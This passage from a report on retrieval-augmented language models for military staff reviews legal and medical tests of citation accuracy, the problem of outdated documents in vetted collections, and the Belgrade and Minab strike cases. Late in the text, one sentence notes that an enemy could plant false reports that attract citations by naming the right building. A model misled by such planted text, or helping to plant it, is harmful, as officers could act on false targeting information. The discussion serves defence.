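| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 22.0 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 13.7 |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5 | 48.3 | 32.1 |

On the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest claim-level rate, 1.5 percent. A vendor could fairly advertise that as 98.5 percent of claims supported, yet one answer in five contained an unsupported claim. The reason is the number of claims. If each claim fails independently with probability *e*, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one failure with probability

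$$A=1-(1-e)^n$$

With a failure rate of *e* = 0.015 per claim and *n* = 17.9 claims, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24 percent. At the same rate, a staff paper with 50 claims would contain at least one failure 53 percent of the time.

Thirty of the 149 answers (20.1 percent) contained at least one unsupported claim. This is lower than the predicted rate because the unsupported claims cluster in the same answers. Fifteen answers had one, eleven had two, three had three, and one had five, for a total of 51. One would expect this clustering if a model that overlooks an exception to a rule then writes several sentences that assume the rule has none.

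The failures are more clustered than the gap between 24 and 20 percent suggests. The 1.5 percent figure seems to be an average of each answer's failure rate, which gives short and long answers equal weight. Of roughly 2,670 claims in total, 51 failed, or 1.9 percent. If those failures had fallen at random, about 43 answers would have contained at least one, and about seven would have contained two or more. Instead, 30 answers contained at least one, and 15 contained two or more. Differences in answer length explain only a little of this clustering.

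Because unsupported claims cluster, more answers are free of them than would be expected from the claim-level rate. But an answer with one unsupported claim has a 50 percent chance of containing another, so an officer who finds one should recheck the whole answer.

Three systems had the same answer-level error rate on the GDPR, 20.1 percent, for different reasons. GPT-5 with keyword search made few errors per claim but wrote long answers. GPT-4 with the E5 retriever made twice as many errors per claim, but its answers were less than half as long. The retriever mattered as much as the model, since GPT-5's answer-level error rate rose from 20.1 to 36.2 percent when E5 replaced keyword search.

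The 8.3 percent failure rate for GPT-5 on the civil code is probably too low. Das and colleagues also report a strict rate that counts only contradicted claims. By their definitions, these are a subset of the failures, so the strict rate should never exceed the ordinary rate, but here it is 16.6 percent, twice as high. The two rates probably come from different checks, and the true share of faulty answers may be closer to one in six. Das and colleagues leave expert review of the claim labels to future work.

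To test whether the results would hold on new questions, a legal expert wrote 142, half on each law, and the researchers ran six of the systems on them. The GPT models again did better than Llama overall, but the best system changed, so a system that does best on one set of questions may not do best on another. With GPT-4 and E5, 4.2 percent of the GDPR answers and 8.5 percent of the civil code answers contained failures. With GPT-5 and keyword search, the rates were 22.5 and 33.8 percent, and the civil code result was no better than that of Llama with E5.

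### Questions built on a false premise

One benchmark question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

GPT-5 with keyword search had no failures on the benchmark's false-premise questions, but there are only 13 of them. The expert's set has more, including 26 on the GDPR, and the same system failed on 31 percent of those 26. All six systems failed more often on false premises than on any other category of GDPR question, with rates from 11.5 percent for GPT-4 with E5 to 53.9 percent for Llama with keyword search. On the civil code, false premises were the worst category for only two of the six.

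By contrast, Magesh and colleagues had found that the products they tested were most accurate on questions with false premises. Going along with the user's mistake contributed to at most 6 percent of any product's hallucinations. When one question assumed an outdated time limit for lawsuits, Lexis+ AI corrected the mistake and cited the amended statute.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. For false-premise questions, Magesh and colleagues also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no pertinent sources. Das and colleagues count any unsupported claim as a failure, so a system can reject the premise and still fail because of a sentence in its explanation. The premises also differed in plausibility. Few models would accept that a pedestrian can steal sunlight, but a requirement in data protection law for a public registry sounds plausible. A mistaken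 premise from a staff officer who knows the subject would usually be plausible too.

### When a real citation does not license the claim

Every rate above depends on what counts as support. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that the usual tests are too lenient. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists, concerns appeal deadlines, and gives 30 days, but the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the case had been against a private company.

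Taranukhin and Shwartz call the missing property warrant. They define it as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. An authority warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. Comparing a sentence with its cited passage checks whether the authority supports the claim, but may miss the other conditions. Similarly, the January report on Building 14 would not warrant a claim about what the building is in late March, because the report would not be current.

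They add that a good answer depends on what the authority allows. The tool may need to narrow its claim, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a premise or decline. For the Veterans Affairs question, it should give both deadlines and explain which one applies.

To try out the idea, researchers wrote three answers to each of six legal questions. One answer applied the default rule, one refused broadly, and one gave only as much as the authority allowed. All six default answers named a real, relevant source or type of source, but only one was warranted. The refusals contained no false claims, but all six failed because they withheld information the user could safely have had. The pilot shows that people can apply the labels, but it does not measure how often real tools fail, because the researchers wrote every answer themselves.

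A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases "that do not stand for the principles" the tools attribute to them. In Magesh and colleagues' test, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. That case does describe the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in the same decision.

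In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, faulted a lawyer over a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the brief cited real legal authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. Demir cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 court cases with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That total isn't an error rate for closed collections, because nobody counts the filings without such errors, and Afane and colleagues attribute most of the reported incidents to consumer chatbots.

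Taranukhin and Shwartz would also weight errors by the harm they can do. If *w*(*c*) is the weight of a claim, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{c} w(c)\,[c\text{ is unwarranted}]}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

where the bracket equals 1 for an unwarranted claim and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer makes 18 claims and gets only the deadline wrong. The plain claim-level rate is 1 in 18, or 5.6 percent. If the deadline has a weight of 10 and every other claim a weight of 1, the weighted rate is 10 in 27, or 37 percent. The weights in this example are invented, and choosing real ones would take expert judgment about which mistakes cost users the most.

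Lawyers disagree about what the law is, and Taranukhin and Shwartz say a benchmark can record this disagreement as its own label. Labeling every claim is also expensive. They estimate that a first set of 250 questions would need 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and they would not leave high-risk claims to automatic checkers alone. They acknowledge that the extra work would be less urgent if scoring for warrant rarely changed which tools looked best. Testing that would require outputs from real systems, which they propose as the next step.

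## Whether citations and quotations support the claims: medical evidence

Magesh and colleagues scored about 200 answers from each legal tool by hand. Medical researchers have used software to compare statements with their sources, which lets them test far more text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of the responses were not fully supported by their cited sources, and some were contradicted by them. Doctors' independent assessments supported the results.

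Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half the responses were not fully supported. If the unsupported statements were spread randomly, many more responses would contain at least one, so they probably cluster in some answers, as they did in the legal test by Das and colleagues.

Those models could cite any page on the web, whereas a military system would cite a small vetted library.

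### Quoting from four clinical guidelines

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) tested models on a library of four clinical practice guidelines, which are official treatment recommendations, from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. Like doctrine manuals, the guidelines have numbered sections, many rules that apply only under stated conditions, and wording that shows how firm each rule is.

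A language model wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines. For each subsection, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash read a short summary of every guideline section and picked about four sections per question. This search found the section the question came from 92 percent of the time. Vector search found it 80 percent of the time and keyword search 73 percent, although both returned five sections. All fourteen models in the main test received the same sections, so differences in their scores come from how they wrote and quoted.

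The prompt asked for two or three short sentences. After each claim, the model had to cite a section and copy a short passage from it word for word. Software then checked whether each claim had a citation and whether the quoted words appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. Finally, a language model judged whether the quotations alone supported every point in the claim.

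The table gives results for nine of the models as percentages of each model's claims. The last two columns come from a search for missing evidence and from a second prompt, both explained below.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Fully supported | Supported after search for missing evidence | Fully supported with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
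| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

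Most models could copy text accurately. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6 percent of its claims. It wrote about 2.4 claims per answer, so if the unsupported claims were spread randomly, about half of its answers would contain a claim that a reader could not fully confirm from the quotations.

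These figures vary somewhat between runs. Opus scored 43.4 and 43.2 percent in two repeat runs, so its 37.1 percent was the lowest of three results. GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4 percent over its three runs. The figures also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labeled 70 claims by hand and agreed with the main judge on 91 and 89 percent of them. Both models scored lower under a stricter judge, xAI's Grok 4.3, but the gap between them was similar.

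### Quotations that prove part of a claim

Opus attached exact quotations to 645 claims. The quotations fully supported 244 of the claims, partly supported 399 and did not support two. In one partly supported claim, Opus wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

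Added details like this accounted for 347 of Opus's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, Opus stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, for example by changing "should" to "must". In nine it applied a rule to too many patients, and in five it presented an association as a cause.

An answer about Building 14 could fail in the same way. It might state that a fairly reliable source identified the building as a clinic on 20 March, and quote the report's words "Building 14 is a clinic". The quotation is exact and relevant, but it doesn't include the date or the source's reliability, and the officer needs both to decide how far to trust the report.

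Long claims are harder to support, and Opus wrote more of them than GPT-5.4 did. Opus's quotations fully supported 59 percent of its claims under 25 words but only 28 percent of those with 35 words or more. Still, length explains only a small part of the gap between the models. Quotations fully supported 38 percent of Opus's quoted claims and 77 percent of GPT-5.4's. If Opus had written GPT-5.4's mix of short and long claims, with the same success rate at each length, its figure would have risen to about 45 percent.

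Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the missing evidence was in the sections the models had read. For each partly supported claim with an added detail, a language model searched those sections for text that would complete the support, and software confirmed that any text it returned matched the source word for word. For Opus, the search found such text for 316 of 345 claims, raising its share of supported claims from 37.1 to 85.1 percent.

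Most of Opus's unsupported details were therefore in the guidelines, but the answers did not show where. A builder could add the same search to a finished system so that officers see the fuller quotations. The search's weakness is that the software rechecked only that the new text was verbatim, and a single model judged whether it supported the rest of the claim.

After the search, 98 of Opus's 658 claims still lacked full support. Thirteen had no exact quotation, and 31 had an unsupported detail. The other 54 exaggerated the strength or scope of a recommendation, or claimed a cause where the guideline reported only an association. More quotations are unlikely to fix these 54, because the claims go further than their sources. In military doctrine, such errors matter more than a missing date, because "should" leaves a commander room for judgment and "must" does not.

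Some of the shortfall came from the prompt, which had asked for a short passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point in the claim, full support rose to 54.0 percent for Opus and 88.2 percent for GPT-5.4, but fell from 13.2 to 8.3 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

The test was also close to a best case, as the researchers acknowledge. Every question had an answer in the guidelines, but staff officers will often ask questions their collection cannot answer.

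### Real documents attached to the wrong claims

Most tools cite a whole document rather than an exact passage, which makes a wrong citation harder to notice. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, audited 4,863 citations from three downloadable models that researched unsolved biomedical questions with search tools. About 35 (0.7 percent) pointed to a record that did not exist. Of the citations to real records, 15.9 percent did not support the claim according to one judging model, and 10.6 percent according to another.

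In one answer about the safety of mRNA vaccines, a model gave an efficacy of about 91 percent against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right, and the answer named the correct trial, but the link led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Checking only that the link worked would not have caught the error. Similarly, a military system could correctly state that Building 14 is a clinic but cite the January report, which identifies it as a headquarters.

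The 15.9 percent could be too high or too low. The judging models read only titles and abstracts, though a judge that read the full text of 149 papers gave a similar rate. In a small check, people without medical training flagged fewer wrong citations than the models did. But the first judge rated only 37 percent of the citations as fully supporting their claims and 47 percent as partly supporting them. Partial support was the most common problem, as in the Johns Hopkins test.

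Jeong also found large differences between models. GLM-5.1 invented about 15 percent of its identifiers, mostly registration numbers of clinical trials. On a set of 525 questions drawn from research priority lists, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 used no tools in more than 60 percent of runs, and declined or answered from what they had learned in training. This is another reason to make the search compulsory in a system restricted to an approved collection.

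Checking whether a source exists can also produce errors. The audit's first pass counted temporary lookup failures as missing records, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold.

### Whether the model used what it cited

A citation that fully supports its claim can still be unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense. In *MedCite*, for example, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer medical questions from trained-in knowledge alone. Software then searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and attached the top results to each statement.

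Together, the attached papers fully supported 79.7 percent of GPT-4o's statements and 60.9 percent of a small Llama model's. The search for papers began after the models had finished writing, so the papers could not have influenced the answers. A high rate of support therefore does not show that a system bases its answers on its document collection.

In ordinary retrieval systems, the model receives the documents first and writes the citations itself. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, to find out what makes it cite. They asked it short factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and told it to cite the document only for information it took from the document.

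Each question ran twice. In one run the document was a sentence containing the answer, and in the other it was a sentence of the same form about something else. The researchers then copied the model's internal values at a single point from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the change in its tendency to cite:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{unrelated}}}{\Delta_{\text{relevant}}-\Delta_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

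Here Δ is the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. The subscripts mark the run with the relevant document, the run with the unrelated document, and that second run after the patch. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

The word "Uganda" appears in the question in both runs, but copying the model's internal representation of that one word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. Early layers had apparently marked "Uganda" as a name that also appears in the document. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that the model may make it while writing the answer without basing it on the answer.

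This evidence comes from one small model, one-sentence documents and simple facts. The researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not test directly whether the two processes are separate. The design may also have encouraged name matching. The unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so a model could cite correctly just by checking whether the name in the question appeared in the document. A harder test would use a document that names Uganda but does not give its capital.

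The model also cited poorly to begin with. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, it cited exactly the right ones 0.1 percent of the time. Strengthening the components the researchers had identified raised this to 2.4 percent.

Larger commercial tools also mistake mentions for evidence, though perhaps for other reasons. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three of them 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. All three tools correctly identified the 18 articles in which the pattern matters, but they also classed between 40 and 79 percent of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A patrol report that mentions Building 14 only as a landmark could similarly be cited as a source for what the building is.

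An officer might ask the model whether an answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what determines the reply in four downloadable models. A model stores internal values for each piece of text it reads or writes, and uses them when it writes later text. The researchers let a model answer a question, changed some of these values, and then asked where the answer came from.

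Removing or replacing the document's stored values after the answer never changed the reply in the main test, even though the models could quote the replacement document. The researchers then paired two runs with the same question and answer but different documents. In every case, copying the stored values for the question and answer from one run to the other changed the reply to match the run the values came from. The replies therefore depended on information stored at the time of answering, not on rereading the document.

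Such a trace could help a builder detect where an answer came from, but it may record only that a relevant document was available. When a document gives an answer that the model also learned in training, the experiments cannot show which source it used. Afendulev and colleagues also left out runs in which the model's original answer or source report was not the expected one, so their results explain how the reports arise but do not measure how often they are right.

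Developers seldom measure faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the papers introducing three openly available search agents report the quality of the answers but not how many citations are faithful. A force that controls its own collection can test faithfulness by changing "14 days" to "7 days" in a copy of the manual, asking the same question again, and checking whether the answer changes.

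### Carrying the results over to military collections

The strongest reason to expect similar failures in military systems is that they work the same way as legal and medical ones, often with models from the same companies. Adding documents has reduced errors in both law and medicine but has not eliminated them. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* found that GPT-4o answered 60 percent of neurology questions correctly without documents and 87 percent with guideline documents, but 4 percent of its answers with the documents were still wrong.

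The kinds of failure found in medical tests probably carry over to military use better than the failure rates do. In the Johns Hopkins test, changing one instruction moved Opus's result by 17 points, so a figure from a medical prompt is a poor predictor of the result from a military one. The medical results also apply better to doctrine than to intelligence, because medical guidelines, like doctrine manuals, set out what an institution recommends.

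Military questions also tend to involve several levels of authority, which many tests leave out. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a military safety benchmark, ties each question to a single doctrine source to avoid mixing authorities. This simplifies scoring but removes a common difficulty. US joint doctrine takes precedence over one service's doctrine when they conflict, and a commander can set a stricter rule for a unit. Suppose the brigade's standing orders require reports no more than 7 days old. An answer of "14 days" with an exact quotation from the 2025 manual would pass every check in the Johns Hopkins test and still be wrong for that brigade.

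Zhang and colleagues chose word-for-word quotations because busy clinicians can't open every cited document, and staff officers may have even less time to check during a battle. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes checking as an extra task for users who already have a convenient answer from the interface. A judge and opposing counsel have reasons to look up a lawyer's citations, but a commander may act on a staff answer before anyone else reads it, so the same error rate could do more harm.

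Secrecy affects what a system finds and what outsiders can learn about it. In the weather study, one coding agent found 42 of the 102 articles without a library login and 82 with one, and a second agent's count rose from 15 to 79. A retriever that runs with a user's clearance is limited in a similar way, so a test by people with full access would overstate what an officer with a lower clearance receives.

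Outsiders also can't repeat most military tests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) keeps its doctrine-based questions private for national security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can request an audit. Experts wrote some of those test sets, but software generated others from official documents, and military experts have not reviewed all of them. Jeong's audit checked about 360 citations in reference answers written by a model. Nearly every link worked, but about 74 percent of the citations did not support the claim. A force that generates its test with software therefore needs experts to check the answer key as well as the answers.

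Secrecy could make it easier to tell whether a model used its documents. No model learned about Building 14 in training, so correct details in an answer almost certainly came from a report. Public manuals are more like clinical guidelines, which a model may know from training and cite without using.

The medical tests also did not account for deliberate deception. Their guidelines came directly from medical societies, whereas an enemy may try to plant false reports in a military collection. Van Dort and Heuss warn that someone who knows what triggers a citation could more easily insert unfaithful ones. If name matching matters as much in other models as in theirs, a planted report could attract citations just by naming the right building.

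Models used in the field may be weaker than frontier models. The Pentagon's plan to put frontier models on its secret networks would help, but a headquarters cut off from data centers may have to run a model small enough for its own computers. Three lightweight models in the Johns Hopkins test did far worse than the rest. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, which makes it hard to match a quotation to a claim, and about a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the source. Searching for more evidence helped these models much less, because many of their claims had no usable quotation.

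Size and price are still poor guides, because GPT-5-mini had the highest share of fully supported claims of all fourteen models. A unit that has to use a small model should test that model on its own manuals, with the prompt it intends to use.

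## Out-of-date and mistaken documents in an approved collection

The Johns Hopkins researchers scored answers against four medical guidelines that they took to be correct and current. An armed force can't assume the same about its own collection, because reviewers approve a document once and it can later go out of date. Models usually follow the documents in their prompt, so an error in the collection tends to reach the officer with a working citation.

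### How a vetted document becomes wrong

A US Army manual normally lists, near the front, the publications it supersedes, but other documents can still quote their rules. Suppose a training plan from 2022, a course handout and a set of briefing slides all quote the 90-day rule from the 2019 edition of *Target Validation*. If an administrator deletes that edition, the rule remains in the other three documents, just as Lexis+ AI found the overruled *Casey* standard in a case that no court had overturned. An army can also replace a few pages of a manual by issuing a numbered change, which leaves one chapter of the original text out of date and the next in force.

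An intelligence report can go out of date unnoticed when a building changes use. An agency can also withdraw a report, for example after learning that a source invented a claim in it. By then analysts may have copied the claim into daily summaries, target folders and longer estimates, each with its own title and date. Deleting the original report leaves those copies in place, and software can't find them unless each one records which report the claim came from. Other documents were already wrong when they were approved, for example because a collector confused two buildings or a clerk mistyped a grid reference.

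Even slow change adds up. Suppose 3 percent of the building records in a collection become wrong each year and nobody rechecks any of them. After *t* years the share of wrong records is

$$w(t)=1-(1-0.03)^t$$

which gives 3 percent after one year, about 14 percent after five and 26 percent after ten. An answer that lists ten buildings from five-year-old records would then have a 78 percent chance of getting at least one wrong, if the errors are independent. The 3 percent is invented, and a city at war would change faster.

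The same formula gives an expiry date for each record. A staff that accepts at most 5 percent wrong records has to recheck each one after about 20 months, or after about four months if it accepts only 1 percent. Records of things that move need a much shorter limit. If 5 percent of field headquarters move each day, about half have moved after 14 days, so a limit suited to buildings would be nearly useless for them.

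### Why similarity search does not prefer the newer text

The similarity score does not factor in a document's date, so whichever edition of *Target Validation* is closer to the officer's phrasing ranks first. Asking for the "current" limit helps little, because old manuals also use the word "current".

Old text can also outnumber new text. Suppose five passages score almost the same, one from the 2025 edition and four from older documents with the 90-day rule, and the retriever keeps three. If small differences in wording make the order roughly random, the 2025 passage is left out of the prompt 40 percent of the time. When it is included, so are two old passages, and models tend to give the answer that most of the passages support.

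An Army tool used an outdated manual for a doctrine test, and the cause is not public. DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* reported that it was unclear which data the tool drew on, so the old manual could have come from a search or from the model's weights.

A tempting remedy is to mark down older passages. One common way multiplies the similarity score by a factor that halves every *H* days, where *a* is the passage's age in days:

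$$\text{score}=\text{sim}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})\times 2^{-a/H}$$

With a half-life of 30 days, the January report on Building 14 falls from 0.84 to 0.17 on 24 March, while the March report falls only from 0.79 to 0.72. An officer would want the March report ranked first, but the manual's score falls too. Even if the Army had published the 2025 edition on 31 December, its score would drop from 0.74 to 0.11, and any report from 23 March with a similarity of 0.12 would outrank it, whatever its subject. A half-life of one year would rank all four documents sensibly, but it would reduce the score of a ten-year-old manual to almost zero, even if nobody had replaced it.

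Builders also have to choose which date to count a document's age from. If a daily summary of 22 March repeats the claim from January that Building 14 is a headquarters, the summary is two days old, but the observation behind it is more than two months old. Software that counts from publication would treat the summary as the most recent document on the building, and an officer who read the 14-day rule literally might accept it as current.

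### Effective dates, version links and expiry

Ordinary software can do better if the collection records more about each document. For doctrine, every passage needs the date it took effect and, once something replaces it, the date it lapsed. The retriever then considers only the passages for which

$$t_{\text{effective}}\le d<t_{\text{lapsed}}$$

where *d* is the date the question concerns. Usually that is today. An investigator who asks whether a strike in 2022 followed the rules needs the 2019 edition, however, which is a good reason to keep superseded manuals and filter them out of everyday searches.

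A version link is a record that one passage replaces another. Software can use these links to swap an old passage for its successor before the model reads it, and to flag a training plan that relies on an out-of-date edition. People have to create the links, though, which is hard when paragraphs split, move or disappear between editions. When a new edition drops a rule without comment, the old passage has no successor to link to, and only someone who knows both editions can tell whether the writers dropped the rule on purpose.

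Captain Jonathan Nicholson, in a paper that Air University summarizes, recommends retrieval for the military because units can update it with new documents in real time. This is true of adding documents, but rescinding a rule requires the extra records.

Intelligence reports need expiry rules, but expired reports should remain searchable even though they no longer count as current evidence. Expiry means only that nobody has checked the information recently. If the only report of a clinic at an address is a year old and the software hides it, a search will turn up no reason to spare the building. A careful designer would therefore make reports that support a strike expire sooner than reports of reasons not to strike.

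Leaving the dates to the model is riskier because, as Chen, Qian and colleagues found, comparing sources step by step did not clearly help Gemini 2.5 Flash with altered dates. To measure its own exposure, a force could take 200 paragraphs that changed between two editions, ask one question about each, and count how often the retriever ranks the old text above the new. This tests only the retriever, so nobody has to grade written answers.

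### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Errors in vetted records had serious consequences long before language models existed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director Tenet (1999) explained the causes to a US House committee in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*.

The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA had its street address but needed coordinates, and an intelligence officer estimated them with land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate position. The officer mistakenly picked the embassy, some 300 meters from the right building.

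Staff then checked several databases for embassies, hospitals or other sensitive sites near the coordinates. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave its old address, about four miles away. The CIA stated that databases at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the mapping agency NIMA and the US European Command lacked the right location. According to the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, the main map in use, from 1997, also showed the old site.

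Reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a NIMA analyst had put into the database, but this check was circular and could not reveal the original mistake. A language model that read all these records would have found that they fully agreed.

Out-of-date data did not cause the first error, but Tenet argued that correct databases would have exposed it, because the check would have shown an embassy at the target.

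The correct address was in the files. US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 report gave its address, but the report was mainly about something else and nobody entered the address in the databases. A retrieval system would have had an advantage because it searches the full text of reports, not only the fields that someone filled in. But it would still have needed the right question. Tenet pointed out that nobody putting together a target package on a supply agency would reasonably have asked where the Chinese embassy was, and a search for the agency would probably not have returned a passing mention of an embassy. The useful question is what else stands at the coordinates, but a text search would do poorly at matching coordinates with a street address.

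Tenet also told the committee that the databases existed to catalog targets, so places to avoid got little attention, and that maintenance was often the first work to stop when resources ran short. Hess (2000) reported in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* that Tenet had listed the state of the databases among his top concerns in a secret paper two months before the bombing.

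### The school in Minab

In a more recent case, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike remains officially unexplained. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), at least 120 children died, while Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave the clearest official statement on responsibility. He told a congressional committee that his staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents and that only the strike on the Minab girls' school "correlated with a U.S. strike" (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*). In the same answer, he called the site an active base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

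No published official finding explains why a missile hit a school. In a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators complained that Congress had not received the investigation, which had reportedly been ready since April. The Associated Press (2026) wrote that month that the administration had neither formally released findings nor directly accepted blame. In mid-October, DeCamp relayed a Bloomberg report that top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the investigation until after the November elections.

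It has not been officially established whether out-of-date target data played a part in the strike on a school in Iran, though unnamed officials have said that it did. The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported a preliminary finding that it did, but people briefed on the inquiry told the paper that investigators had not yet determined why old information was in use or who had failed to verify it. Kaine (2026), a senator who wrote to the defense secretary about the case, used the word "allegedly". President Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or a mistake was "possible", according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*.

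Two of the unconfirmed accounts matter for the design of retrieval systems. Cohen's sources said that the databases carried warnings about old intelligence and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for speed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, described an analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. If the investigation confirms both, flagging expired records would not have been enough, and a search would have found the correction only if someone had connected that tool. The people quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the error to human analysts.

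The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) described MIDB, the DIA's main database on foreign forces and infrastructure, as "unable to meet current needs". Its planned replacement, MARS, was on track for full operation in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. The 2020 audit is not evidence about what happened in Minab.

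### What a source grade tells the reader

The Belgrade target package also contained no caution about how the officer had located the building, so reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff assumed that the location was accurate. Tenet told the committee that the mistake "took on the mantle of fact". Intelligence services grade their reports to prevent this, but a summary that leaves out the grade can present a doubtful report as fact.

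| Letter | Reliability of the source | Digit | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for a judgment | 6 | No basis for a judgment |

The analyst assigns the letter and the digit separately, because a reliable source can pass on an improbable story. F and 6 mean "unknown", so a builder who converts the grades to numbers and ranks by them would wrongly put a new informant's F6 report below an E5 report, which analysts have judged improbable and know to come from an unreliable source.

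Two US directives govern how finished intelligence analysis handles such information. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. It also assigns probability ranges to terms, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely". It distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, and analysts must not mix the two in one sentence. ICD 206 requires citations in finished products and calls for descriptions of the sources' strengths and weaknesses.

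If a model reduces the March report to "Building 14 is a clinic", the officer doesn't see the C3 grade and can't tell whether the source saw patients or heard about them from a neighbor.

Combining judgments loses more of the uncertainty in them. For example, three estimates might be that a battalion has likely moved into a district, that its commander is likely with it, and that it is likely preparing to attack. A model could merge them into "The battalion and its commander have moved into the district to prepare an attack." If each estimate has a 70 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 34 percent, which is "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. Real estimates about one battalion would be linked, so the true figure would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 70 percent.

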